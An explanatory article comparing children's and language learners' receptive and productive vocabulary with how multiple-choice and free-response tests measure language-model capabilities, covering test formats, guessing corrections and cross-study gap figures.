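# Receptive and productive knowledge, and what AI capability evaluations measure

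## What receptive and productive knowledge are

A person shows receptive knowledge by understanding or recognising something that somebody else presents, and productive knowledge by supplying the word, sentence or answer themselves. Clinicians often write "expressive" instead of "productive". If a fifteen-month-old can find her shoe among the things on the floor when her father asks for it, but cannot yet say "shoe", linguists describe her as having receptive but not productive knowledge of the word. The receptive-productive gap is the difference between receptive and productive scores on the same or matched items.

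Young children typically understand more words than they say. Between the ages of one and two, they come to understand requests such as "give daddy the ball", according to University of Michigan Health-West's *Speech and Language Milestones, Ages 1 to 3 Years*. At fifteen months, a child tries to say one or two words besides "mama" and "dada", according to the milestones of the American health system PeaceHealth. Understanding begins much earlier. *Development of the N400 for Word Learning in the First 2 Years*, a review of infant research, cites experiments in which six-month-olds matched words such as "sock" to the right object. The 77 infants in *Moderating Effects of Early Pointing on Developmental Trajectories of Word Comprehension* understood about 51% of the words on a standard checklist at fifteen months and said about 6%. At eighteen months, they understood 61% and said 17%. The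 comprehension figures are probably less reliable than the speech figures, because parents fill in such checklists and *A Concurrent Validity Study of the Mullen Scales of Early Learning* questions whether children truly understand every word their parents tick.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes do something that looks similar. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give an example from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with up to ten options each. With the options in view, the model DeepSeek v3 picked the right one. Asked the same question without them, it gave a wrong answer. One example proves little, but the pattern is common. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put one day's news questions to six chatbots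 in both formats. The chatbots got 86.9% right when they could choose among five options and 70% to 71% when they had to answer unaided, and every one of them did worse unaided, by 11 to 22 points. They could search the web in both conditions, so this gap is not purely one of memory. (A list of five candidate answers probably also helps a chatbot decide what to search for.)

Psychologists' distinction between recognition and recall fits the DeepSeek example more exactly. Recognition is picking the right answer from those shown, and recall is retrieving it without seeing it. They differ in how much help the test gives, whereas receptive and productive knowledge differ in what the person does with the language. Tests of receptive knowledge often use recognition and tests of productive knowledge often use recall, but a receptive test can also require recall. A learner of French who reads "chaussure"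 and writes "shoe" beside it shows receptive knowledge of the French word, but has to recall its meaning. If the teacher had printed four English meanings underneath, the learner would only have needed to recognize the right one.

DeepSeek v3 read a question and wrote a response both with and without answer options, but the text it read contained the right answer only when there were options. Describing a model as having a receptive-productive gap is therefore an analogy, though a usable one, because the model has to recognise the answer when it is given options and supply it otherwise.

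### Competence and performance

None of these terms describes what the child knows apart from any test of it. The usual term for that is competence, which Noam Chomsky defined in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language". He distinguished it from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker who had unlimited memory, was never distracted and made no slips. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so linguists have to infer the rules that the speaker has mastered. Chomsky was writing about grammar, but people who apply the two terms to AI systems use them for knowledge and skill of any kind, including chemistry and programming.

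The distinction between receptive and productive knowledge is not the same as the one between competence and performance. Chomsky explicitly rejected a version of the view that understanding belongs to competence and speaking to performance. A grammar in his sense describes the knowledge that speakers and hearers both use, and is not a model of either. Hearers can also fail to understand sentences that the grammar allows. The rules of English allow "The shoe that the child whom the visitor greeted dropped is red," but many readers lose track of who dropped what because one relative clause sits inside another. They don't have this trouble with "The visitor greeted the child who dropped the shoe."

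Chomsky attributed the difficulty to limited memory. A listener can follow clauses that pile up at one end of a sentence, but a clause in the middle forces the listener to remember the unfinished outer part while working through the inner one. He suggested more tentatively that relative clauses inside relative clauses might be especially hard because the mind has difficulty starting its procedure for analysing one kind of phrase while it is still running that procedure. On either account, the failure occurs in understanding the sentence, before anyone has to speak. A reader with pencil and paper can usually work the sentence out, which suggests that the reader had the grammatical knowledge all along.

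Understanding a sentence is also a performance, so a receptive test doesn't measure competence directly. *Lexical-Semantic Development in Bilingual Toddlers at 18 and 24 Months* describes a computerised comprehension test in which a toddler sees two pictures and is told to touch one of them. She must pay attention, remember the word and reach for the right picture even if the other one is prettier. Requirements like these, which go beyond the knowledge a test is meant to measure, are called task demands. The test can also overstate her knowledge, since a child who knows none of the words and touches pictures at random will be right half the time.

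Two receptive tests with different demands can give different results for the same child. *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition* tested 24-month-olds on links between words and objects, once by where they looked and once by where they pointed, and the two tests suggested different knowledge. Looking still helped to predict pointing, but how well depended on the experimental condition.

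Chomsky knew of no procedure that could extract competence from data, and he held that anyone who proposes a test of competence must first check it against clear cases of what speakers tacitly know. Linguists can do this because native speakers agree about plenty of sentences. An evaluator of an ordinary language model has the right answers to the questions, but usually has no separate set of cases in which it is clear what the model itself knows.

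### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, called the token probability. A selection procedure then adds one token to the text, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. This repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete. Evaluators can adjust the random draw, and the best-known setting for doing so is temperature. Lowering it makes the draw favour likely tokens more. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it.

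Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, pointed out that a researcher can test the same set of probabilities in two ways. One is to grade what the model writes. The other is to compare the probabilities of several candidate answers and give credit if the right one scores highest. The results can be very different. In an invented example, the right answer to a question has a probability of 0.04, three wrong candidates have 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002, and the remaining 0.943 is spread over everything else the model might write. The right answer scores highest among the four candidates, with about 70% of their combined probability (0.04/0.057), but a single random draw from everything the model might write will produce it only one time in 25.

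If each draw has a 4% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* independent draws is right is 1 − 0.96^*k*. That is about 64% for 25 draws and 98% for 100, though someone still has to pick out the right one.

Comparing probabilities might therefore reveal knowledge that doesn't show in a model's writing. It might also pick up faint preferences of no practical use. When Chandak and colleagues applied this method to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on hard mathematics problems, the results had almost no relation to whether the model could write a correct solution. Agreement was 0.07, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They suggest that the method suits current models poorly because they get part of their ability from writing out their reasoning before they answer.

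In multiple-choice tests of chatbots, by contrast, the evaluator usually prints the options under the question and the model writes the letter of its choice. Because the options are now part of the model's input, the model computes different probabilities, and Hu and Frank's point about a single underlying distribution no longer applies. Chandak and colleagues describe this as a shift from generating a correct answer to separating it from the wrong ones.

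Choosing a correct answer from a list can be much easier than producing one. Balepur and Ravichander's slides for the 2024 paper *Artifacts or Abduction* include a question about the zeros of the polynomial x³ + 2x + 2 in arithmetic modulo 7. The options are "1", "2", "2, 3" and "6". Someone who knows the algebra can check that 2 and 3 give 14 and 35, both multiples of 7. Someone who doesn't can get the same mark by choosing the only option that contains two numbers.

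Chandak and colleagues measured how well a model can score from such cues alone by training a small model on the options without the questions. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give 10%. This does not show that DeepSeek v3, or any other model, relies on the cues when it also has the question. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a comparison of 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the options. Models built to reason at length before answering were especially good at using the options, and harder wrong answers did not reliably prevent this.

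A free-response test removes the options, so the model has to retrieve the answer or work it out. Lucky guesses become rare, but grading becomes harder because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Evaluators increasingly use other language models to grade. In the news study by Suzgun and colleagues, three language models graded 850 answers and all agreed on 805.

Removing the options can also make a question unanswerable or unclear. "Which of the following is true?" has no answer without a list, and many other questions rely on the options to show what sort of answer is wanted. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions for such reasons. A gap in accuracy is evidence about the model only if it remains on questions that still have a single clear answer. They found such a gap on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy fell by over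 20% without the options.

### What evaluators want to know

A capability evaluation is a test meant to establish what an AI system can do. Developers and regulators use these evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations use them to judge whether it can automate particular tasks, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines capability evaluations as tests of a model's performance on certain tasks. It also warns that a careless evaluation can miss capabilities that a model has but does not show under default settings. In Chomsky's terms, the score measures performance, but people who use it to make decisions need to know about something closer to competence.

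A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under the test conditions used. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, sampling or training to get a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating many answers and choosing the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have sometimes elicited latent capabilities from models long after release.

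Giving a reader pencil and paper to untangle a nested sentence is elicitation in roughly this sense, because it changes the conditions without changing the reader's knowledge of grammar. The Institute's definition covers experiments that "unlock or enhance" a model's abilities, and enhancing an ability is different from unlocking one. For example, internet access enhances a model's abilities by letting it look up a fact that it never learned in training.

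A model that recognises an answer but does not produce it may be like a toddler who understands a word but does not yet say it, with the ability in place and production to follow. That prediction is a good one for children. The infants who said about 6% of the listed words at fifteen months said around 48% at twenty-four months. The prediction looks less safe for a model. A child has to learn to plan and control the movements of speech, whereas a language model is made to produce text, as Hu and Frank observe. They also decline to treat a small model as a young child and a large one as an adult. A released model does not ordinarily mature by itself, so production would have to come from a better prompt, more attempts, further training or a successor model. The model may also have chosen correctly only because the options gave the answer away. What can an evaluator conclude about the abilities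 of a model that chooses the right answer but produces a wrong one?

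## How linguists measure what people understand but do not say

Parents can observe their child saying a word, but they can only infer that she understands it from how she behaves when somebody else says it (Styles and Plunkett, 2009). They can record the day she first says "shoe", for example, but not when she first understood it. Every receptive test relies on this kind of inference. The child fetches something, looks somewhere or touches a picture, and the researcher has to decide whether knowing the word is the best explanation.

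### Parent checklists

The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories are checklists of early words that parents fill in. They grew out of work by the psychologist Elizabeth Bates and her colleagues in the 1970s and 1980s. *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* describes a version with 396 words, in which parents mark each word that their infant "understands" or "understands and says". The child is not tested, and a word counts as known if the parent marks it.

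Marchman and Dale (2023), in *The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories*, explain why researchers trust parents to report what a child understands. Parents have watched their child for hours in many settings, whereas a clinic visit is short. Refusing to cooperate with a stranger also doesn't lower the child's score. The scores are fairly stable, with a test-retest reliability of .87, where 1 is perfect.

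However, stability shows only that parents answer consistently. Suppose a girl fetches her shoes whenever her father puts on his coat and says "shoes". He may mark the word as understood both times, although she might be responding to the coat. Parents also have to give a yes-or-no answer about knowledge that comes in degrees. *Interrogating Early Word Knowledge* (Weaver and Saffran, 2025) gives the example of a child who uses "apple" correctly for slices of apple but then also uses it for oranges.

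Parents seem to be aware that comprehension is harder to judge than speech. When Weaver and Saffran asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, the ratings averaged 96 for words their child said, 80 for words the child only understood and 74 for words the child didn't know. The standard forms cover comprehension only up to about 18 months, and those for older children cover only speech.

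### Looking while listening

A second method requires only eye movements from the child. She sits on her caregiver's lap in front of a screen showing two pictures, such as a ball and a shoe, and hears "Look at the ball!" In *Roses Are Red, Socks Are Blue*, the pictures appeared in silence for two seconds before the voice began and stayed for one second after it ended. The caregivers wore opaque sunglasses so they couldn't see the pictures and steer the child towards the right one.

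Researchers usually score accuracy as the time the child spends looking at the named picture, divided by the time she spends looking at either picture. With two pictures, chance is 50%. They also measure reaction time, but only on trials where she is looking at the wrong picture when the word begins, because those are the only trials where she has to move her eyes.

The details of scoring vary. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank, Marchman and colleagues pooled 26 datasets covering 2,555 English-speaking children between six months and six years old. They found no consensus on how long to measure after the word begins, so they tried windows ending at two and at four seconds. The longer window tracked age more clearly. An average session produced about 15 usable trials, five or six of which yielded a reaction time. That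 is enough to compare age groups, but it is very little evidence about whether a particular child knows a particular word.

Looking time can also mislead because some pictures are more interesting than others. Weaver and Saffran corrected for this by taking the share of time a child looked at a picture in the two seconds before she heard its name and subtracting it from the share afterward. A child who looks at a dog 60% of the time before hearing "dog" and 65% of the time after scores five percentage points, rather than the fifteen she would score if compared with chance.

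The other picture is a less obvious source of error. Toddlers tend to assume that an unfamiliar word names an object whose name they don't yet know, which psychologists call mutual exclusivity. If a child sees a rabbit and a sock and hears "bunny", she may look at the rabbit only because she knows the other thing is a sock. She then gets credit for a word she doesn't know. Students eliminate answers on multiple-choice exams in the same way, and children may do this from about 17 months.

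### Touching the named picture

In the touchscreen test described earlier, a toddler must deliberately choose which of two pictures to touch. The child may touch the right picture, the wrong one or neither, and a simple score counts both a wrong touch and no touch as failures.

In *Looking and touching*, Hendrickson, Mitsven and colleagues recorded toddlers' eye movements during such a test. The toddlers looked at the named picture faster on trials where they then touched the wrong one than on trials where they touched nothing. The researchers concluded that a wrong touch indicates partial knowledge of the word, and that no touch reflects a true failure to connect the word with the object.

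The second half of that conclusion is probably too strong. Hendrickson and Friend found in *Quantifying the Relationship Between Infants' Haptic and Visual Response to Word-Object Pairings* that infants who touched nothing still looked at the named picture more than expected by chance, so some of them presumably knew something about the word. A bored or shy child might also be slow to look and unwilling to touch, regardless of what she knows.

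In *Assessing a continuum of lexical-semantic knowledge in the second year of life*, Hendrickson, Poulin-Dubois and colleagues reported that partial knowledge of a word at one age predicted how well the child would understand it later. Even at 22 months, children sometimes looked quickly at the right picture and then touched the wrong one, so a test that recorded only touches would have missed what they knew.

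### How far the infant measures agree

Houston-Price and colleagues (2007) compared parents' checklists with looking. They showed infants pairs of pictures for which, according to the parents, the infant knew either both names or neither. The infants looked more at the named picture in both cases, which suggests that parents underestimate what their children understand. Elimination doesn't easily explain the result, because the infants supposedly didn't know the name of the other picture either. (If the parents were wrong about that one, they had underestimated there too.)

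Weaver and Saffran tested the same relationship word by word, with 52 infants aged 18 to 20 months. The eight nouns ranged in difficulty from "ball", which nearly all parents of 18-month-olds say their child understands, to words such as "peas", which about half say their child understands. Each infant saw 32 pairs of pictures, with four different pictures for each noun and no pairing repeated. The infants looked at the named picture 58% of the time, and as a group they reliably recognised four of the eight words.

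The parents' reports did not significantly predict where the infants looked, though in the simplest analysis the result only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). Infants' looking at the named picture rose by about 14 percentage points for words that parents said their child used, 8 points for words they said the child only understood, and 3 points for words they said the child didn't know. We would expect this order if the parents were roughly right, so the result is better evidence of weak agreement than of no agreement.

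Infants did better on a word they supposedly didn't know when they knew the name of the picture beside it, as mutual exclusivity would predict. Once Weaver and Saffran's analysis took account of both words, the parent's report on the named one did predict looking. Agreement between parents' reports and infants' eye movements also rose with the parent's confidence. Each extra point of confidence raised the odds of agreement by 1.8%, so a parent who was 20 points surer had odds about 43% higher, though this analysis was not planned in advance. The amount of time a parent spent with the child made no difference to agreement.

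These infants said fewer words than most children their age, and parents of such children often underestimate comprehension, so the two methods may agree better for other children. Styles and Plunkett found agreement when the two pictures were related in meaning, such as a cup and a bowl. But when the methods give different results, researchers can't simply treat one as correct. Weaver and Saffran point out that earlier studies usually did this, some relying on the parents' reports and others on where the infants looked.

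### Tests for second-language learners

Older learners can read and follow instructions, so a tester can ask them about hundreds of words. The quickest format is the yes/no test, in which learners go down a list and mark the words they know. Because learners could mark every word, test makers add invented words such as "brendle" as foils, which are wrong options or invented items that reveal guessing. Even an honest "yes" may mean only that the learner has seen the word before, which is not enough to understand a sentence that contains it.

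Multiple-choice tests measure whether learners recognize a word's meaning. In the Vocabulary Size Test, learners see a word in a sentence that doesn't give its meaning away, then choose from four definitions. In the older Vocabulary Levels Test, they match three definitions to three of six words. A learner who knows none of the words has a one-in-four chance of answering each item correctly on the first test and about a one-in-six chance on the second.

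Translation tests measure receptive knowledge when students translate from the foreign language and productive knowledge when they translate into it. They don't give students options to choose from, but they are harder to mark. In *Receptive and productive knowledge of frequent and infrequent vocabulary*, Mochizuki used a computer program that accepted eight Japanese answers for "nation" but rejected correct answers that students typed in katakana, one of the Japanese scripts.

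Testers must also choose between strict scoring, which gives credit only for fully correct answers, and lenient scoring, which also accepts partly correct ones. Mochizuki describes a 2008 study by Stuart Webb in which 83 Japanese students translated words in both directions. For the rarest words, their productive score was 65% of their receptive score under strict spelling rules and 94% when Webb accepted minor misspellings.

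Laufer and Nation (1999), in *A vocabulary-size test of controlled productive ability*, used sentence completion to test whether learners could produce words. One item was "The garden was full of fra___ flowers", with the answer "fragrant". Without the first letters, a learner could write "pretty", and the test would not show whether they could produce "fragrant". Laufer and Nation gave the fewest letters that would rule out other answers, and adjusted the items until at least six of seven native speakers could complete each one. They ignored minor spelling and grammar errors. The test had 90 items in five bands, most of them based on how common the words are. Average scores rose from 21.7 among tenth-graders to 55.8 among first-year university students of English.

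The sentence-completion test measures controlled productive ability, which is the ability to supply a word when a tester asks for it. A learner who can complete "fragrant" from its first letters may still avoid it in an essay because she is unsure how to use it. Webb objected that the first letters may be enough for a learner to recognise the word, so he considered sentence completion closer to a strict receptive test than to a productive one. He also criticised studies that compare it with the Vocabulary Levels Test, because the two tests differ in the chance of a lucky guess and in whether the learner has to recall anything, as well as in the direction of the task.

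### Four ways of knowing a word

Batia Laufer and Zahava Goldstein (2004) separated direction from recall by testing the same words in four modes. In their terms, "active" means going from a meaning to the foreign word and "passive" means going from the foreign word to its meaning. For an English speaker learning French, the modes look like this:

| Mode | The learner sees | The learner has to |
| --- | --- | --- |
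| Active recall | "shoe" | write "chaussure" |
| Passive recall | "chaussure" | write "shoe" |
| Active recognition | "shoe" and several French words | choose "chaussure" |
| Passive recognition | "chaussure" and several English words | choose "shoe" |

Only active recall requires productive knowledge. Active recognition sounds productive, but the foreign word is already on the page.

Laufer and Goldstein tested 435 high-school and university students on 30 words at each of four frequency levels. Active recall was hardest, followed by passive recall, active recognition and passive recognition, and this order held for both common and rare words. Difficulty therefore depended more on whether learners had to recall the answer or only recognize it than on whether they went from meaning to word or from word to meaning.

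Mochizuki found the same order among 85 Japanese students of English. Out of 125 words, they averaged 50 in active recall, 71 in passive recall, 98 in active recognition and 107 in passive recognition. The recognition items had five options, so some correct answers were lucky guesses. Correcting for blind guessing, as explained below, lowers the two recognition scores to about 91 and 102 but does not change the order.

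Practice is harder to rule out. Mochizuki's students took the four tests in order of difficulty, hardest first, so each later test gave them another encounter with the same words. Laufer and Goldstein varied which of the two middle modes came second, but they also began with active recall and ended with passive recognition. Testing recall first makes sense because a recognition test would show learners the answers to a later recall test. A cleaner design would give different groups of learners different modes.

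Mochizuki also concludes that learners acquire each word in four stages, from passive recognition to active recall, but average scores at one point in time can't establish that. In a 2016 study by Benjamin Kremmel and Norbert Schmitt, learners could explain only about 75% of the words that other tests had indicated they knew, and one of those tests required them to supply the word. Some learners could apparently produce a word in a test sentence without being able to say what it meant. The order seems more reliable as a ranking of test difficulty than as a description of how learners acquire each word.

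### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a learner taking a yes/no test knows a share *k* of the real words and marks all of those. She also marks some of the words that she doesn't know, at a rate *g*. Her hit rate *h*, the share of real words that she marks, is then

*h* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*.

The tester can't observe *g*, but can observe the false-alarm rate *f*, which is the share of invented words that she marks. If she treats unknown real words just as she treats invented ones, *g* equals *f*, and rearranging gives

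*k* = (*h* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

A learner who marks 70% of the real words and 20% of the invented ones knows (0.70 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 62.5% of the real words.

For multiple choice, the chance that a blind guess is correct replaces *f*. With four options, a raw score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.60.

Both corrections overestimate what a learner knows when her guesses are informed. Real words she doesn't know may still look familiar, because she has met them before or because they resemble words in her own language. Suppose she marks 70% of the real words overall, including 40% of those she doesn't know, but only 20% of the invented words. She then knows (0.70 − 0.40)/0.60, or 50%, of the real words, and the formula overestimates this by 12.5 points. On a multiple-choice test, a learner who can always rule out two of the four options has an even chance on each word she doesn't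 know. If her raw score is 70%, she knows 40% of the words, but the correction gives 60%. Researchers have proposed many other formulas for yes/no tests, but it remains unclear how well they work, according to *Predicting L2 reading proficiency with modalities of vocabulary knowledge* (McLean, Stewart and Batty, 2020).

*Limitations of Size and Levels Tests of Written Receptive Vocabulary Knowledge* (Stoeckel, McLean and Nation, 2020) collects evidence on how often learners choose the right meaning of words they could not explain. It includes only comparisons in which learners took the recall test first and had to answer every question, and people checked all the recall answers.

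| Recognition format | Words tested | Recalled | Recognised | Unrecalled words answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Options one at a time, in the learner's first language | 80 | 31.7 | 38.4 | 13.9% |
| Multiple choice, in English | 80 | 30.9 | 44.8 | 28.3% |
| Multiple choice, in the first language | 80 | 30.6 | 51.3 | 41.9% |
| Multiple choice, in the first language | 80 | 30.9 | 54.2 | 47.5% |
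| Multiple choice, in the first language | 1,000 | 423.5 | 785.1 | 62.7% |

Blind guessing among four options would give 25%. Only the test with English options comes close to that, perhaps because learners find wrong answers easier to eliminate in their own language. In the last comparison, the standard correction for guessing would reduce 785 words to about 713, still far above the 424 the learners could recall. In the first comparison, elimination was much harder because learners saw the options one at a time, did not know how many there would be, and could not return to one they had rejected.

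Some of the remaining difference reflects real knowledge rather than error. A learner who can't explain a word may still know enough to pick out its meaning, and a correction for blind guessing is not meant to remove that knowledge. Whether such knowledge should count depends on what the score is for.

### The dispute over vocabulary size

Stoeckel and colleagues argue that recognizing a word's meaning only when it appears in a list of definitions mostly should not count as knowing the word for reading, because a reader has to retrieve the meaning without a list. In the 14,000-word version of the Vocabulary Size Test, each of the 140 questions stands for 100 words, so every correct answer on a word the learner cannot recall adds 100 words to the estimate. They calculate that a learner who can recall the meanings of 4,000 words would get an estimate of 6,500 by guessing blindly on the rest,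 and of 10,270 at the highest success rate in their table. Paul Nation, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to design the test.

They identify two further problems. Many tests include only one form of a word but give credit for its whole family, so a learner who knows "center" gets credit for "centrality" too. In one study, Japanese university students who knew a base word understood only about 54% of the derived forms tested. The tests also sample few words. A learner who knows exactly half of a band of 1,000 words will score between three and seven on ten randomly chosen ones about 89% of the time, so her estimate could easily be anywhere from 300 to 700. Learners in language programmes typically gain 300 to 500 words a year, so sampling error alone could hide a year's progress or create the appearance of it.

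Webb replied with *A Different Perspective on the Limitations of Size and Levels Tests* (2021), and Stoeckel and colleagues, joined by two co-authors, answered in the same issue of the journal. The argument about word families continued in *Lexical Mastery Thresholds and Lexical Units*, which responds to Laufer's view that counting whole families is appropriate for learners who know at least 5,000 of them. The paper argues that such learners are rare in foreign-language classes, and that even these learners know too few derived forms for teachers to match them reliably with reading material.

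The best argument for recognition tests is that they capture partial knowledge. Laufer and Aviad-Levitzky (2017) pointed out that readers usually have clues from the surrounding text. These clues may make a half-known word clear, much as seeing its definition among four options does. On this view, a recall test underestimates what a reader can use. In their study of 116 learners, recognition and recall scores correlated almost equally with reading, at .91 and .92.

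McLean and colleagues doubt that this comparison was fair. The instructions for the recognition test told learners to skip any word they didn't think they knew, which removed most of the guessing and may have made the two tests nearly interchangeable.

### Which test best predicts reading

McLean and colleagues gave 103 Japanese students the same 1,000 English words in four formats, and compared the results with the students' scores on the reading section of the TOEIC, a standard English exam. The students took the yes/no test first, then active recall, passive recall and finally passive recognition with four options. The researchers then drew thousands of shorter tests at random from the answers, to see how much the results depended on which words a test happened to include. For tests of 100 words, the averages were:

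| Format | Minutes to answer all 1,000 words | Reliability | Correlation with reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no | 75 | .97 | .66 |
| Active recall | 124 | .96 | .74 |
| Passive recall | 118 | .96 | .78 |
| Passive recognition | 84 | .94 | .70 |

Passive recall predicted reading best at every test length reported. Learners can answer recognition items faster, completing about 128 in ten minutes compared with 100 passive-recall items, but at those lengths the correlations with reading were still .70 for recognition and .78 for passive recall. The yes/no test had the highest reliability but the lowest correlation with reading. Part of what it measured so consistently may have been how willing each student was to say yes.

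Active recall, the only productive test of the four, predicted reading better than multiple choice did, even though reading is a receptive skill. A receptive test is therefore not necessarily the best measure of a receptive skill. Like reading, the two recall tests require retrieving something from memory, and they give test-takers little chance to answer by eliminating options.

The exact ranking is less certain than the thousands of simulated tests might suggest. They used different sets of words but the same 103 people, most of them female undergraduates in Japan, so they don't measure how much the correlations would change with other learners. All the words also came from a single frequency band, the third thousand most common. A correlation measures only how well a test orders learners, so a test could rank everyone correctly and still overestimate each person's vocabulary by thousands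 of words.

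## How large the gap gets in people

When children start to talk, their speech is about five months behind their understanding. In *Early lexical development*, Benedict (1979) compared the first 50 words that eight infants understood with the first 50 they said. The infants began to understand words at around nine months and had reached 50 by thirteen months. They began to say words at around twelve months and reached 50 at eighteen months.

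Other researchers have counted the words infants understand and the words they say at a single age. *Comprehension and Production in Early Language Development* (Bates, 1993) describes 27 infants whose parents gave detailed interviews. At thirteen months the infants understood 48 words on average, very close to Benedict's figure, and said 12. *Early acquisition of complex syntax in Mandarin-speaking infants* (Zhu and Gavarró, 2025) uses a parent checklist with 12 infants in China. *Moderating Effects of Early Pointing on Developmental Trajectories* (Perucchini, Bello and colleagues, 2022) follows Italian infants with a 408-word checklist and reports percentages, which the table converts into approximate counts.

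| Infants | Age in months | Words understood | Words said | Words understood per word said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American (Bates) | 13 | 48 | 12 | 4.0 |
| Chinese (Zhu and Gavarró) | 13 to 16 | 42 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Italian (Perucchini and colleagues) | 15 | 208 | 24 | 8.5 |
| Italian (Perucchini and colleagues) | 18 | 249 | 69 | 3.6 |

The Italian infants' gap fell by more than half in three months when measured as a ratio, but it hardly changed when measured as a difference, going from about 184 words to about 180. The infants had learned to say roughly 45 more words and to understand roughly 41 more. The ratio fell so much because 45 words is a large increase over the 24 they could say at the start.

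Comparisons between the samples are less trustworthy. The Italian parents reported about five times as many understood words as the Chinese parents for children of roughly the same age, but the lists and languages differed, and the parents may also have differed in how readily they ticked a word.

The ratio is hard to follow much further with this method. According to Bates, parents can track what a child understands only until about sixteen months. After that, they tend to say the child understands nearly everything. Zhu and Gavarró's older infants, aged 17 to 21 months, said 67 words on average, but their checklist, like others for toddlers, didn't ask about comprehension. The count of understood words therefore stops at about the age when speech begins to grow quickly.

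Children of the same age also differ a great deal. In the youngest Chinese group, one infant understood 2 words and another understood 88. In a sample of 659 children aged 8 to 16 months, Bates reports a correlation of .65 between words understood and words said, or .45 after controlling for age. Some of these children understood 150 words or more and said almost nothing. In an earlier study, Bates and her colleagues found that this pattern tends to persist in the same child from 13 to 28 months, so a temporary lapse or inattentive reporting by a parent doesn't fully explain it.

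The gap also depends on the kind of word. Alcock (2017), in *Production Is Only Half the Story*, interviewed the parents of 208 Kenyan infants who were learning Kiswahili or Kigiriama. Verbs made up 12 or 13 of the 50 words that the most infants understood, but only one of the 50 that the most infants said. A checklist with many verbs would therefore probably show a larger gap than a checklist of animals and toys, even for the same infants.

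The size of the gap depends heavily on how words are counted, as Bates's study of 27 infants shows. In interviews, their parents said they could say 12 words, but in two hours of observation at home and in the laboratory they said an average of 1.69. In a test where they had to pick a familiar object out of three, they did barely better than chance. A researcher relying only on the observations and the test would have concluded that the infants could understand and say very little, and would have found almost no gap. Bates thought the interviews reflected what the children could do, while the observations reflected what they were willing to do in a short time. There is good reason to prefer the interviews here, because the parents' reports of comprehension predicted scores on a vocabulary test fifteen months later (a correlation of .56) and the laboratory test did not.

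### Older children

The largest comparison includes 101,250 children aged two to nine in sixteen developing countries. Marc Bornstein and Charlene Hendricks (2012) used data from a household survey designed by UNICEF and found that comprehension exceeded production only slightly. Both rose with age until about five and then levelled off.

The survey's questions are too coarse to establish that the infant gap has nearly closed by the time children start school. The question about understanding was whether the child, when told to do something, seems "to understand what you are saying", and 97.8% of the answers in Mongolia were yes (National Statistical Office of Mongolia, *MICS 2005*, 2025). For speech, interviewers in Laos asked parents whether the child speaks at all, and could add that "any recognizable words" would count (World Bank, *Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey 2006*, 2015). For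 children aged 2 to 14, 98.4% of the answers were yes.

A two-year-old who understands 600 words and says 20 would get a yes to both questions, and so would a talkative nine-year-old. If 98% of children pass the question about speech, the pass rate for comprehension can be at most two percentage points higher, however many more words the children understand than say. Questions like these can identify a child who doesn't speak at all. If Bornstein and Hendricks used measures like these, their result means that most children over two can both understand and speak, which is compatible with a large gap between the number of words they understand and the number they say.

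### Second-language learners

Estimates of the share of receptively known words that second-language learners can also produce vary widely. Schmitt's review, *Size and Depth of Vocabulary Knowledge*, cites one estimate of 92% and another, for fairly rare words, of 16%.

Many of the studies combine the Vocabulary Levels Test, in which learners match words to definitions, with Laufer and Nation's sentence-completion test. Laufer (1998) used the sentence-completion test to estimate that Israeli high-school graduates could produce about 2,550 word families (a family is a word and its derived forms). Laufer and Paribakht (1998) gave both tests to learners of English in Israel and Canada. The Israelis recognised a little over 4,000 families and could produce a little over 3,000. The students in Canada recognised about 6,500 and could produce about 4,000. The students in Canada knew more words but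 also had the larger gap, about 2,500 families compared with about 1,000.

These totals combine common and rare words. The next table gives the productive score as a percentage of the receptive score at four frequency levels, with the most common words at the 2,000 level. It covers Laufer and Paribakht's two groups, 142 German university students tested by Erwin Tschirner, and a group of Japanese learners tested by Rob Waring, all from Schmitt's review.

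| Learners | 2,000 level | 3,000 level | 5,000 level | 10,000 level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel | 94% | 76% | 62% | 46% |
| Canada | 84% | 58% | 63% | 44% |
| Germany | 84% | 66% | 46% | not tested |
| Japan | 56% | 32% | 16% | not tested |

With one exception, in Canada, the percentage falls as the words get rarer. Lucky guesses would create this pattern by themselves, although the natural interpretation is that learners know rare words less well and so are less able to produce the ones they recognise. Suppose a learner can produce every word she recognises, so she has no gap, but on the matching test she gets about one in six of her unknown words right by guessing. If she knows 90% of the common words, her receptive score is 90 + 10/6, or about 91.7%, and her productive score is 98% of that. If she knows 20% of the rare words, her receptive score is 20 + 80/6, or about 33.3%,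 and her productive score is 60% of that. The apparent gap grows because she has more unknown words to guess at.

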